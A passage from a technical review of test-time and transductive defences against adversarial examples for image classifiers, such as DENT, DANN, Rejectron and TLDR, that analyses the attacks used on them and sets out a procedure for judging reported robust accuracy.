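Even this small benefit depends on the order of the data. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 images, perturb them, sort them by their correct labels and send them in batches. DENT then did worse than the static model on all seven networks, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. On the network in the table, accuracy fell to 50.3%.

This may be because DENT's loss rewards spreading predictions evenly across the ten classes, as well as confidence in each label. The even spread prevents the model from giving every image the same label. A random batch of 128 images usually contains all ten classes, but sorting 256 images and splitting them in half leaves only about five in each batch, so the defence pushes some images towards classes that aren't in the batch.

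Under this attack, DENT makes the underlying networks less robust than the static model. Most of their robustness remains, though, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say the attack completely breaks DENT. Transferred AutoAttack images didn't reveal the harm, even in the sorted order. Against those images, DENT matched the static model on one network and did slightly better on the other six.

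### DANN needs the attack on many models

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) come from domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled images of one kind and wants to classify unlabelled images of another kind. An encoder turns images into features, a predictor turns the features into labels, and a discriminator uses the features to predict which of the two sets an image came from. Training adjusts the encoder to increase the discriminator's errors, which makes the features of the two sets more similar.

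Chen and colleagues used this as a defence by treating the perturbed test batch as the second set. They trained a new network from scratch for every batch, with no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, DANN scored 66.6%, compared with 39.5% for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and zero for an ordinary one. The Fixed Point Attack reduced DANN's accuracy to 54.0%, while GMSA reduced it to 5.5% with the average loss and 8.6% with the minimum loss.

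On MNIST the choice of loss mattered much more. DANN kept 96.8% accuracy under the Fixed Point Attack and 79.4% under the average version of GMSA, but only 6.2% under the minimum version. The average version had seemed to work in the attacker's own simulation of the defence, where its best batch reduced accuracy to 11.0%. But when the defender trained on the same batch with different random choices, accuracy was 79.4%.

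Chen and colleagues explain in the earlier version that this batch had never fooled all the rehearsed models, some of which still had up to 71.3% accuracy on it. Step 5 of the attack probably also contributed, because it trains one model on each of ten batches and picks the best batch, which favours batches that happened to produce a weak model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the defence five times on the chosen batches, the results varied little, which suggests that the 11.0% was a lucky result for the attacker. An evaluator could avoid this problem by training several models on each candidate batch before choosing a batch.

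The earlier version also tracked the attacks round by round. The Fixed Point Attack usually didn't produce stronger batches over time, but the minimum version of GMSA did against DANN. That would be expected if the Fixed Point Attack was cycling, as in the example with A and B.

### Several causes behind the same failure

AutoAttack overstated the robustness of all three defences, but each required a different change to the attack. For DENT, it was enough to perturb every image and aim for confident errors. RMC also required the attacker to simulate the update, and DANN required one batch that fooled many possible models. So if AutoAttack fails against a transductive defence, an evaluator can't conclude that the defence's training defeated it.

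These differences depend partly on the set-up. In the earlier version of the work, the Fixed Point Attack alone reduced DANN to 8.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.0% in the later version. This may be because the two papers describe different weights for the term that makes the features alike. Evaluating RMC+ also required GMSA, while evaluating the original RMC hardly did. So the strength of the attack an evaluator needs depends on how much the model changes from round to round, which the method's name doesn't reliably indicate.

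### Transductive adversarial training

One defence, transductive adversarial training, kept a clear advantage under every attack. The defender waits for the test batch, then adversarially trains a network from scratch with fresh random choices. The defence's lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a static adversarially trained network. On MNIST the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%.

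Despite its name, the defence doesn't seem to learn from the test batch. Chen and colleagues describe training the final network independently and checking whether the perturbed images transfer to it. Private randomness is then the natural explanation for the gain.

Palumbo and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested retrained networks that had no reject option, with and without the test images in the training data. Under GMSA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.6% either way. On MNIST it was 90.0% with the test images and 93.5% without them, so including the test images did not improve accuracy on either dataset.

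Keeping the trained network secret can help the defender. Suppose training produces one of two networks with equal probability. On a certain image, perturbation A fools only the first network and perturbation B fools only the second. An attacker who knows the network can always cause an error, so each network has a robust accuracy of 0% on this image. If the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the defender trains, they can only guess which one will work, and the defence classifies the image correctly half the time.

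If some perturbation C fooled both networks, the advantage would disappear. A defence of this kind can never do worse than the average of its networks, however strong the attack. With s for the defender's random choices and f_s for the resulting network,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbf 1\big[f_s(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f_s(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big]$$

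The left side is the accuracy when one perturbation has to work against all the possible networks, and the right side is the accuracy when the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each. The inequality holds only if training does not use the test batch. RMC trains on the test images, so it can be less robust than its static model.

A stronger attack could therefore remove some or all of the gain, but couldn't make the defence worse than ordinary adversarial training. There are several reasons to expect at least some reduction:

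- The two figures come from different attacks. Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack for the static network, and PGD with the cross-entropy loss and no restarts for the retrained one. On two other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that appear in both versions of their work, AutoAttack gave results 1.6 and 2.5 points lower than PGD. A similar difference here would account for part of the 8.8-point gain.
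- They attacked at most ten networks at once. When training ignores the batch, the average version of GMSA is simply EoT over the defender's training runs, and ten samples may be too few. Transferred PGD images from a single network left 59.1%, and attacking up to ten lowered this to 54.1%. More networks might lower it further.
- They didn't use the search for confident errors that worked against DENT. Confident errors may also transfer better between separately trained networks.

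The minimum version of GMSA did worse here than the average version, leaving 57.8% robust accuracy. If nine of ten networks are easy to fool on an image and the tenth is not, the minimum version works mainly on the tenth. The average version can neglect the tenth and still cause an error nine times out of ten, because the defence draws its network at random.

The earlier version of the work included a similar defence, which combined adversarial training with DANN's feature matching. Its lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.5%, compared with 41.1% for adversarial training alone. The later version used different networks, so it is hard to tell whether feature matching added anything to the effect of fresh training.

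Retraining for every batch takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, it required 110 passes through the training data, with ten PGD steps for each update. If the test images really make no difference, a defender could train a stock of networks in advance and use each one once. The protection would last only as long as the networks stayed secret, and an attacker who could submit the same images repeatedly would get a new chance with each network.

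### Later tests

Palumbo and colleagues took the accuracies they list for RMC, DANN and transductive adversarial training from the 2021 paper and did not remeasure them. Their closest result to a replication is the 51.6% accuracy for retrained networks, 6.8 points above their static baseline of 44.8%. But the five people who wrote the 2021 paper also co-wrote the newer one, and the attack is again GMSA with ten rounds.

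No independent team seems to have retested RMC, DENT, DANN or transductive adversarial training by December 2026, though such a test could be easy to miss. In 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen compared earlier attacks with their own, but those earlier attacks target methods that adapt to changes such as noise or blur, not defences against attackers.

One of these studies is indirectly relevant to DENT because Su and colleagues attacked Tent, the method on which DENT's confidence objective is based. Without an attack, adaptation lowered the model's error rate from 82.1% to 63.5%. Their strongest attack on Tent raised it to 78.0%, which removed most of the benefit. The damage can build up in Tent because it keeps its updates from one batch to the next, whereas DENT discards its updates after every batch, which should limit the harm to the batch that contains the malicious images.

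## Defences that combine rejection with transduction

Once the attacker accounted for retraining, most of the transductive defences in the last section did little better than a static model. In theory, seeing the test batch should help much more if the defence can also reject inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that such a defence can limit its errors on any test inputs, without assuming a perturbation budget.

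### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Neither rejection nor transduction would be enough alone. A classifier that cannot reject inputs has to guess when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A fixed selective classifier can reject such inputs, but if it accepts even one input that it mislabels, the attacker can fill the whole batch with copies of it. A transductive defender can notice the copies because it sees the whole batch.

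The game that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse has three steps:

1. The defender trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs.
2. The attacker receives n clean test inputs from the same distribution and replaces as many of them as they like with anything at all. The attacker knows h, the training data, the correct labels and the defender's algorithm.
3. The defender examines the resulting batch and decides which inputs to reject.

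Let d be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers the defender may choose from, and suppose that one classifier in the set is always right. Then with probability at least 1 − η, the share of the batch that the defence accepts and mislabels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{n}$$

The same limit applies to the share of original clean inputs that the defence would reject. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 17%, compared with 1.5% for the 2021 transductive guarantee, which assumes a perturbation budget. Lowering this limit to 1.5% would take almost two million training inputs and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some sets of classifiers.

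The limit on rejections applies only to clean inputs. If the attacker changes every image, the defence may reject the entire batch without violating the guarantee.

### Rejectron and URejectron

Rejectron, the algorithm behind the guarantee, searches for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a set share of the batch, not counting inputs already rejected. It then rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such classifier remains.

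Suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line that label everything to their right positive. The training inputs are −1 and 1, h has its threshold at 0, and the set share is 25%. The attacker sends −1, 1, 0.3 and 0.3. A threshold at 0.4 fits the training data as well as h but labels both copies of 0.3 negative, so it disagrees with h on half of the batch. Rejectron therefore rejects everything between 0 and 0.4. Every threshold that fits the training data gives −1 and 1 the same labels as h, so the algorithm stops and labels those two inputs.

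The proof relies on the correct classifier being a possible rival. If h mislabelled more than the set share of the accepted inputs, the correct classifier would disagree with it on all the mislabelled ones, and Rejectron would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so it should rarely reject clean test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

URejectron is a version of Rejectron that needs no labels. It looks for any two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It has the same limits on errors and rejections as Rejectron and can handle more than two classes, but it sometimes rejects inputs unnecessarily. For example, if the attacker sent many copies of 6, URejectron could reject them because thresholds at 5 and 7 agree about both training inputs but disagree about 6. Rejectron would accept them because every threshold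 that fits the training labels classifies 6 as positive.

### URejectron in practice

In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used only the simplest form of URejectron, with a single round. They trained a discriminator to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected any input it classified as a test input with enough confidence.

The task was to recognise eight handwritten letters. For each letter, the attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. These copies made up half of the test batch. With a suitable threshold, URejectron had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that doesn't use the test batch, rejected 24% of this batch and 21% of ordinary letters, so the copies barely raised its rejection rate.

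The experiment in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) was an easy test. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer objected that thousands of near-identical images are very easy to identify, that the evaluation left out the full algorithms, and that the attacker didn't take the rejection rule into account. The theorem allows for an attacker who knows the rule, but the experiment didn't include one.

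Chen and colleagues tested the same single-round version on ten classes of German traffic signs, using a ResNet-18 classifier with 99.6% accuracy on clean images. Half of each batch was adversarial. URejectron worked as intended on images from PGD, but its discriminator accepted images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the perturbation, and these caused many errors, probably because they were too similar to clean images. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary therefore works well against URejectron, although it is a poor choice against defences that reject inputs near the boundary.

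Chen and colleagues also brightened the clean images slightly. The classifier still labelled 98.9% of them correctly, but URejectron rejected them all. The guarantee allows these rejections because brightened images don't come from the training distribution, but they would make the defence hard to use on a real road.

Palumbo and colleagues then designed an attack for URejectron that runs GMSA with a loss pushing each image towards both a wrong label and the discriminator's "training" class. URejectron's robust accuracy was 72.1% on MNIST but only 14.5% on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a threshold so high that the defence rejected nothing. At low thresholds it rejected nearly every image and scored close to zero. This test counts rejecting an unchanged image as an error, so an attacker can defeat a defence that rejects everything by leaving the images unchanged.

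The theorem doesn't rule out such results. With 10,000 training inputs, its limit falls below 100% only if the VC dimension is less than about 350, and deep networks have much larger VC dimensions.

### How TLDR works

Palumbo and colleagues went back to bounded perturbations and built a defence called TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). After receiving a batch, the defender trains a new network h from scratch with fresh random choices, by minimising

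$$\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(h(x),y\big)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{z}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(h(z+\delta),\hat y(z)\big)$$

The first sum is adversarial training on the n labelled training images. The second covers the m test images z. The defender doesn't know their correct labels, so this term uses the network's current label ŷ(z) instead. It rewards the network for giving the same label to everything near z, whether or not that label is right. If the attacker has pushed an image well past the boundary, the term may make the wrong label more stable.

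Palumbo and colleagues set λ to 0.176, which gives the test images 15% of the total weight, and use the term only in the second half of training. The defence then also rejects inputs near the decision boundary, using a radius of a quarter of the perturbation budget.

### Why the theorem uses a third of the budget

The design follows from a theorem about an idealised version of TLDR with a rejection radius of ε/3. Suppose the clean input is 1, the budget ε is 0.9 and the attacker sends 0.1. The proof uses 0.7, the point a third of the way from the clean input to the perturbed one, and assumes that the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/3 = 0.3 of that point, from 0.4 to 1.

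The clean input lies in that range, so if the classifier labels it correctly, it also labels 0.4 correctly. The defence accepts 0.1 only if the classifier gives one label to everything within 0.3 of it, from −0.2 to 0.4. This second range also contains 0.4, so if the defence accepts 0.1, it gives the correct label. If the defence rejects 0.1, that isn't an error, because the attacker has perturbed the input. If the attacker leaves the input at 1, the intermediate point is also 1, and the defence accepts it with the correct label.

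The smallest radius for which this works is ε/3, because three radii must cover the distance ε from the clean input to the perturbed input. The first goes from the clean input to the intermediate point, the second from there to the shared point, and the third from the shared point to the perturbed input.

The 2021 transductive theorem then bounds the classifier's error rate, provided that some classifier in the set makes no errors at twice the radius, or 2ε/3. Without a reject option, the theorem gives the same bound only if some classifier makes no errors at 2ε. For the same data, rejection therefore appears to let TLDR tolerate perturbations three times as large.

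### When no classifier qualifies

The defender sees only the perturbed input, and the intermediate point could be anywhere within ε of it. To be safe, the learner has to require a single label around every point in that range. In the example, the classifier must give one label to everything from −0.8 to 1. If the training inputs are −1 and 1, it must also be correct within 0.3 of each, so its threshold has to lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and no threshold meets both conditions.

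The set of classifiers that the theorem covers is then empty, so the theorem doesn't specify what the defence should do. Palumbo and colleagues point this out. They can guarantee in general that the set isn't empty only if some classifier makes no errors at 2ε. The theorem was meant to relax that condition.

They do give an example where the set isn't empty and rejection makes a large difference. The clean inputs are −1 and 1, thresholds must be whole numbers, and the budget is just under 1.5. The attacker can move every input to zero, so a learner that must always answer gets half of them wrong. The training data rule out every threshold except zero, and a defence that uses this threshold and rejects everything within 0.5 of it makes no errors. But this defence doesn't need to see the test batch, so the example shows the value of rejection, not of combining it with transduction.

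The 2026 results on fixed classifiers further weaken the case for the theorem. A defender could train a fixed classifier at a budget of ε/2 with Montasser's bagging method, whose data needs also grow only linearly with the VC dimension, and then reject every input within ε/2 of the boundary. By the converse of the half-radius theorem, the result would be robust with rejection at ε. This approach needs a perfect classifier only at ε/2, a weaker condition than needing one at 2ε/3, and it always produces a classifier without using the test batch.

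### What counts as an error for TLDR

TLDR has no guarantee in practice, so its robustness has to be measured. If xᵢ is a clean test image, yᵢ its label, zᵢ the image the attacker sends and f the defence trained on the whole batch, the robust error is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\Big[\big(z_i=x_i\ \text{and}\ f(z_i)\neq y_i\big)\ \text{or}\ \big(z_i\neq x_i\ \text{and}\ f(z_i)\notin\{y_i,\bot\}\big)\Big]$$

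The defence must label an unperturbed image correctly, and rejecting it counts as an error. Rejecting an image that the attacker has changed, however slightly, counts as a success for the defence.

This measure is more lenient than robust accuracy with rejection for a fixed model, where an image counts as an error if the defence fails on either the clean version or a perturbed one. Here the model depends on the batch, so each image appears in only one version, which the attacker must choose. If the defence would reject an image when clean but label it correctly when perturbed, an attacker who perturbs it misses an error that the clean version would have caused. The measure also doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, even if the attacker changed one pixel by one level of brightness, and Palumbo and colleagues don't report how small a perturbation can make TLDR reject an image.

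### Rejection-aware GMSA, step by step

Palumbo and colleagues adapted GMSA to this measure. The attack starts with the clean batch and repeats these steps for ten rounds:

1. Train a network on the current batch, as the defender would, and add the reject option.
2. Calculate the robust error of this simulated defence on the batch, and keep the batch if the error is the highest so far.
3. For each image, run PGD on L_REJ, the loss that rewards both a wrong label and distance from the boundary. Use either the average of this loss over all the networks trained so far or the lowest value among them.
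4. For each image, count how many of the past defences reject or mislabel the clean version, and how many accept and mislabel the perturbed one. If the clean version fails more often, put it back in the batch.

Finally, the attack submits the best batch from step 2. However, the printed algorithm never updates its record of the highest error, so an implementation that followed it literally would return the last batch tested rather than the best.

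Step 4 is new. Suppose that after five rounds, four of the five simulated defences reject the clean version of a blurry photograph of a cat, and two accept the perturbed version as a dog. The clean version has succeeded more often, so the attacker sends it unchanged. An attack that always perturbed the image would probably have done worse.

### Five attacks on one defence

The table gives TLDR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-20, under five attacks at the usual budgets. For PGD and AutoAttack, Palumbo and colleagues attacked a network of their own and transferred the resulting adversarial images to the defence.

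| Attack | Allows for retraining | Allows for rejection | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMSA with cross-entropy | Yes | No | 85.3% | 98.8% |
| Transferred PGD with cross-entropy | No | No | 79.4% | 99.1% |
| Transferred PGD with L_REJ | No | Yes | 78.1% | 98.8% |
| Transferred AutoAttack | No | No | 75.6% | 98.9% |
| Rejection-aware GMSA | Yes | Yes | 73.9% | 97.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest attack was ordinary GMSA, which accounts for retraining but not for rejection. An evaluator who used it after learning from DANN and RMC that transductive defences require GMSA would have overstated TLDR's robust accuracy by at least 11.4 points. AutoAttack, which accounts for neither retraining nor rejection, overstated it by only 1.7 points relative to the strongest attack.

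The effect of each kind of knowledge depended on whether the attack also used the other. Replacing cross-entropy with L_REJ lowered the score by 1.3 points when the attack targeted a single network, but by 11.4 points within GMSA, which targets many. Targeting many networks raised the score by 5.9 points with cross-entropy and lowered it by 4.2 points with L_REJ.

The ordinary form of GMSA caused errors on 14.7% of images. Similar ResNet-20 networks that Chen and colleagues trained for their transductive adversarial training mislabelled 11.5% of clean images, so an attacker who sent TLDR the clean batch might have done almost as well. GMSA probably has to compromise to fool up to ten networks at once, which leaves many images only slightly past the final network's boundary, where the defence rejects them. PGD on one network can push an image much further past that network's boundary.

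AutoAttack's good result is harder to explain, because it also tends to stop just past the boundary. Its tendency to return the original image may have helped. Against DENT and SODEF, this wasted chances to cause an error, but here a clean image counts as an error if the defence rejects or mislabels it. If the final network mislabelled 11.5% of clean images, those alone would account for nearly half of AutoAttack's errors. Knowing how many of the errors came from unperturbed images would settle the question, but Palumbo and colleagues don't report this.

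The small gap also raises doubts about the strongest attack. An attack that uses full knowledge of the defence and ten rounds of retraining should do much better than one that accounts for neither rejection nor transduction. On MNIST it did, finding more than twice as many errors as any other attack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack found 24.4% errors and rejection-aware GMSA found 26.1%. There may be few more errors to find, but the two attacks may also have found different ones. In step 4, an evaluator could add AutoAttack's images as a third option alongside the clean and PGD images.

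Palumbo and colleagues checked part of their attack with a binarisation test, which modifies a network so that an adversarial image is guaranteed to exist and then tests whether the attack can find it. The pass mark is 95%. PGD with L_REJ succeeded in about 97% of the CIFAR-10 trials and 94% to 95% of the MNIST trials. But random perturbations also succeeded in more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 trials, so that version of the test was easy. The test also used a fixed network, so it doesn't show whether GMSA finds adversarial images that transfer to a newly trained one.

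### Where the gain comes from

Palumbo and colleagues removed each of TLDR's two parts in turn to separate their effects. They retrained the network for every batch in all four versions. The table gives the result of the stronger form of GMSA.

| Test images in the training loss | Reject option | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 51.6% | 93.5% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% | 90.0% |
| No | Yes | 72.5% | 97.5% |
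| Yes | Yes | 73.9% | 96.7% |

The reject option adds 21 to 22 points on CIFAR-10. Training on the test images adds at most 1.4 points, and on MNIST it lowers the score. The 1.4-point gain is doubtful because it comes from comparing each version under its own strongest attack. When both face the form of GMSA that uses the lowest loss, the difference is 0.6 points. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

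TLDR gains very little from learning from the batch, the step that makes it transductive. But it still differs from a fixed network with a reject option. A fixed ResNet-20 with rejection has two conflicting scores, 45.8% and 63.4%, both well below the 72.5% for a retrained one. The attacker can see the fixed network but has to guess what the retrained one will be like.

That uncertainty seems to matter more when the defence can reject inputs. An image that barely fools the attacker's own networks may also fool the final network, but it is unlikely to be far enough past that network's boundary for the defence to accept it. This would explain why rejection helps more here than it did with fixed networks, where it added 9 to 17 points, though a weak attack could produce the same pattern.

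Under ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, TLDR scored 84.5% and rejected only 0.7% of images. Transductive adversarial training, which has no reject option, scored 81.3%, and a fixed adversarially trained network scored 44.5%. Retraining therefore accounted for about 37 points of the apparent 40-point gain, whereas it added only nine points under ℓ∞. A weakness in the ℓ2 attack or in the fixed network seems a more likely reason for this difference than secrecy being worth so much more under ℓ2.

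### The headline figures

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, robust accuracy at 8/255 with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, is 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. The best published figures listed there for comparison are 71.1% and 42.7%, respectively.

Those figures are for fixed classifiers that label every image, and the evaluators attacked the finished networks directly. TLDR may reject perturbed images, and its attacker never sees the final network. Palumbo and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that robust accuracy is always the share of images on which a defence is correct, and that what counts as correct depends on the setting. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to show what a different setting can offer, but it doesn't show that TLDR's training method is better, because the older networks would also score higher under TLDR's rules.

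TLDR's larger network rejected 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and labelled at least 70.5% correctly. On CIFAR-100 it rejected 17.1% and labelled at least 40.8% correctly. Both shares of correct labels are slightly below the best fixed classifiers' scores, but those classifiers used a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The best fixed network of the same size as TLDR's scored 67.3% on CIFAR-10 and 38.8% on CIFAR-100.

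For the larger network, the paper reports results only for rejection-aware GMSA, the attack that TLDR's designers built. The comparison of five attacks and the test of TLDR's two parts both used ResNet-20, so it is unclear whether AutoAttack would come as close to the best attack on the larger network, or even do better.

### Would 81.6% pass the half-radius check?

In the 2023 version of the paper, Palumbo and colleagues cite Tramèr's check as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. Their 73.9% passes because it is below the 79% that the best classifier had reached at half the budget, 4/255. The later 81.6% would fail against the same 79%, though it might pass against a newer classifier, such as RobustBench's top network. The 2024 version doesn't repeat the check.

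Even the 73.9% figure passes only because the 79% figure comes from a much better classifier than a plain ResNet-20. The next table instead compares TLDR with ordinary adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

| Dataset and network | Plain network, 4/255 | TLDR, 8/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 56.4% | 73.9% | 17.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.2% | 81.6% | 21.4 points |
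| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 30.7% | 57.9% | 27.2 points |

Fixed networks with a reject option only matched the plain networks' scores, but TLDR exceeds them by a wide margin. For a fixed defence, a margin this wide would suggest either a much better way to train classifiers or a faulty evaluation.

TLDR's score has another possible explanation, because the half-radius theorem doesn't apply to a defence that changes with its inputs. The theorem also assumes a defence that handles every input within ε of the clean image, while TLDR's score covers only the one version that the attacker sent. Freezing the network before applying the theorem doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem's search for an accepted input may then find one that fools this particular network, which the attacker couldn't have found without seeing the network. TLDR's true robustness can therefore exceed the half-radius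 limit if uncertainty about the network hinders the attack enough.

A modified version of the check is still useful. An evaluator could train TLDR on a perturbed batch, freeze the result and attack it directly with PGD on L_REJ. The frozen defence is an ordinary selective classifier, so the half-radius limit applies to it. If training on the test images makes almost no difference, keeping the network secret can only help the defender, and the gap between the frozen score and 81.6% would show how much of that figure depends on secrecy or on a weak transfer attack. The fixed WideResNet-28-10 with rejection scored 60.1%, so the gap could be about 20 points, though that network was trained at a smaller budget.

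### What an outside test would take

TLDR takes up to twice as long to train as an ordinary adversarially trained network, and the defender has to repeat the training for every batch. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend it only where users can wait for results, with batches about as large as the training set. An attacker has to do even more training, since ten rounds of GMSA require ten complete training runs. They describe attacking TLDR as extremely computationally intensive, and this also makes it hard for others to test the defence independently.

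Some informative tests need much less computation. Attacking a frozen network takes one training run, and a transferred AutoAttack test takes two, one for the attacker's network and one for the defender's. On ResNet-20, the transferred test came within 1.7 points of the full attack. Running it on the larger network would take little computation and could reveal errors that the designers' attack missed.

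## How to decide whether a reported robust accuracy can be trusted

A reported robust accuracy depends on the defence, the attack and the scoring rules, and most mistakes in the attack or the rules raise the figure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collected the accepted best practices into guidelines, and Croce and colleagues extended them in 2022 to defences that adapt at test time. The procedure below combines the two and adds the steps needed for a reject option or retraining.

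### State the rules, then measure the defence without an attack

Evaluators should first write down what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and when the attacker must commit to the inputs. For a defence that adapts to batches, they should also state the batch size, how much of the batch the attacker controls, whether the attacker can reorder the data, and whether the defence keeps anything from one batch to the next. These choices can reverse a conclusion. DENT, for example, roughly matched its static model until the attacker could sort the images.

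The rules also have to define what counts as an error, preferably with a formula. Papers may differ on whether rejecting an image that the attacker left unchanged is a success or an error.

The next step is to run the defence on clean images and report the shares it labels correctly, rejects and mislabels. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so if rejecting a clean image counts as an error, robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of clean images that the defence labels correctly. A paper that reports a higher figure has either used a more lenient measure or made a mistake.

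Evaluators should also report the rejection rate under each attack, because robust accuracy reveals little about how often the defence gives an answer. Palumbo and colleagues list three MNIST results for TLDR in which robust accuracy was about 97%, but the defence rejected 13%, 59% and 80% of the images.

### Compare it with the static model

A test-time defence is useful only if it does better than the static model it is built on. Croce and colleagues tested nine such defences, and five did no better than their static models.

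If an adaptive defence can also reject inputs, the fairest comparison is with the static model plus a simple confidence threshold, set to reject the same share of clean images as the defence. Otherwise the evaluator may credit adaptation with a gain that comes from rejection. In TLDR, for example, nearly all of the gain over retraining alone came from the reject option.

Comparing two models requires a strong attack on each, though not necessarily the same attack. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* warns against subtracting one defence's accuracy from another's when the attacks differ, which it likens to ranking a network with 99% accuracy on MNIST above one with 95% on CIFAR. Subtracting the accuracies makes sense only if each comes from the strongest known attack on that model.

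Attacking an ordinary static model takes little computation, because the first two parts of AutoAttack are usually enough. Melis and colleagues found that the last two parts lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on three adversarially trained networks.

### Attack the full defence in several ways

Transfer attacks, built on the static model or another public one, are the easiest to run. Croce and colleagues advise submitting the highest-loss perturbation for every image, even where the attack on the static model failed, because that perturbation may still succeed against the full defence. For example, the hedge defence, one of the nine, changes each image to make the classifier less sure of its label. This can turn a correct label into a wrong one if the image is near the decision boundary, where a failed perturbation often leaves it.

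Adversarial images made against a shortened copy of the defence can fool the full defence more often than images made against the static model. The hedge defence takes 20 optimisation steps per image, so Croce and colleagues attacked a version with five steps and tested the resulting images on the full version. On three networks, this left robust accuracies of 61.1%, 59.6% and 45.8%, compared with 65.9%, 65.5% and 54.1% for images made against the static models.

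The next step is to run black-box attacks, because they still work when the defence's gradients are useless. Croce and colleagues suggest Square Attack and RayS, and recommend running both on the static model as well as the defence.

The evaluator should then run a white-box attack on the full defence, such as APGD with several losses and restarts. If the gradients are missing or unreliable, BPDA may help, preferably with more than one approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over its random choices with EoT or fix them at each step. Fixing them also shows how much the randomness contributes. The contrastive purifier scored 58.4% with its randomness and 56.4% without it, so little of its score came from randomness.

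### Build an attack for this defence

All these attacks can fail for reasons specific to one defence, so Croce and colleagues end their list by advising evaluators to always try an attack designed for the defence they are testing.

Tramèr and colleagues designed new attacks on thirteen defences. They read each paper and its source code and looked for reasons why the original attack might have failed. In most cases they then wrote a loss that gradient descent could minimise, chose a method for minimising it, and revised both after seeing what went wrong. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

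If a defence both rejects inputs and retrains, the attack needs to simulate the training and use a loss that accounts for rejection. Without such a loss, GMSA was the weakest of the five attacks against TLDR on CIFAR-10.

A defence still needs careful testing when its mechanism seems plausible. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a recent defence had very little robustness, even though its gradients look meaningful to people, which many researchers would take as a good sign. The paper argues that new defences need unusually strong evidence because so many have failed.

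### Combine the results

Let s(i, a) be 1 if the defence makes no error on input i under attack a, and 0 otherwise. If the defence treats each input separately, the evaluator should count an input as robust only if it survives every attack:

$$\text{fixed defence:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a s(i,a)$$

Combining attacks by using the best one for each image is reasonable because a real attacker could do the same. The effect may be small: combining both transfer attacks on the hedge defence lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points compared with the stronger attack alone.

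If a defence is random, the evaluator should also choose the worst perturbation on one set of runs and score it on another. An evaluator who tries ten attacks and scores each on a single run in effect requires the defence to be right ten times in a row, which understates how often it is right. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* follows this rule by choosing the worst of three perturbations for each web page and scoring it on fresh noise.

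For a transductive defence, the evaluator must score the whole batch under one attack at a time and report the lowest result:

$$\text{transductive defence:}\quad \min_a \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(i,a)$$

In the earlier four-point example, the batch −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 1.7 causes an error only on the third point, and its mirror image causes one only on the second. Counting a point as an error if either batch causes one there would give a robust accuracy of 50%. But the attacker has to choose one batch, and the defence classifies 75% of the points correctly in each.

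An evaluator may still build a new batch from the best perturbations of several attacks. The defence must then retrain on that batch, because the earlier results came from different models. If training is random, the evaluator should repeat it several times and average the scores. If the defence carries its state from one batch to the next, the evaluator must treat the whole sequence of batches as one attack.

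### Warning signs

Some results suggest that an attack has failed even if nobody knows why.

An attack that takes the defence into account should do better than one that doesn't, because it has more information. The AID-purifier paper tested an attack that combined the classifier's loss with the output of the defence's adversarial-image detector, and found it no better than an ordinary transfer attack. Croce and colleagues' direct attack later found many more errors, so the earlier result was not good evidence of robustness.

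Carlini and colleagues warn about one-step attacks that beat attacks with many steps, as happened with the label-consistency purifier.

An attack that barely affects a model already known to be weak is also suspicious. One example is the label-only attack in the anti-adversary defence's own evaluation.

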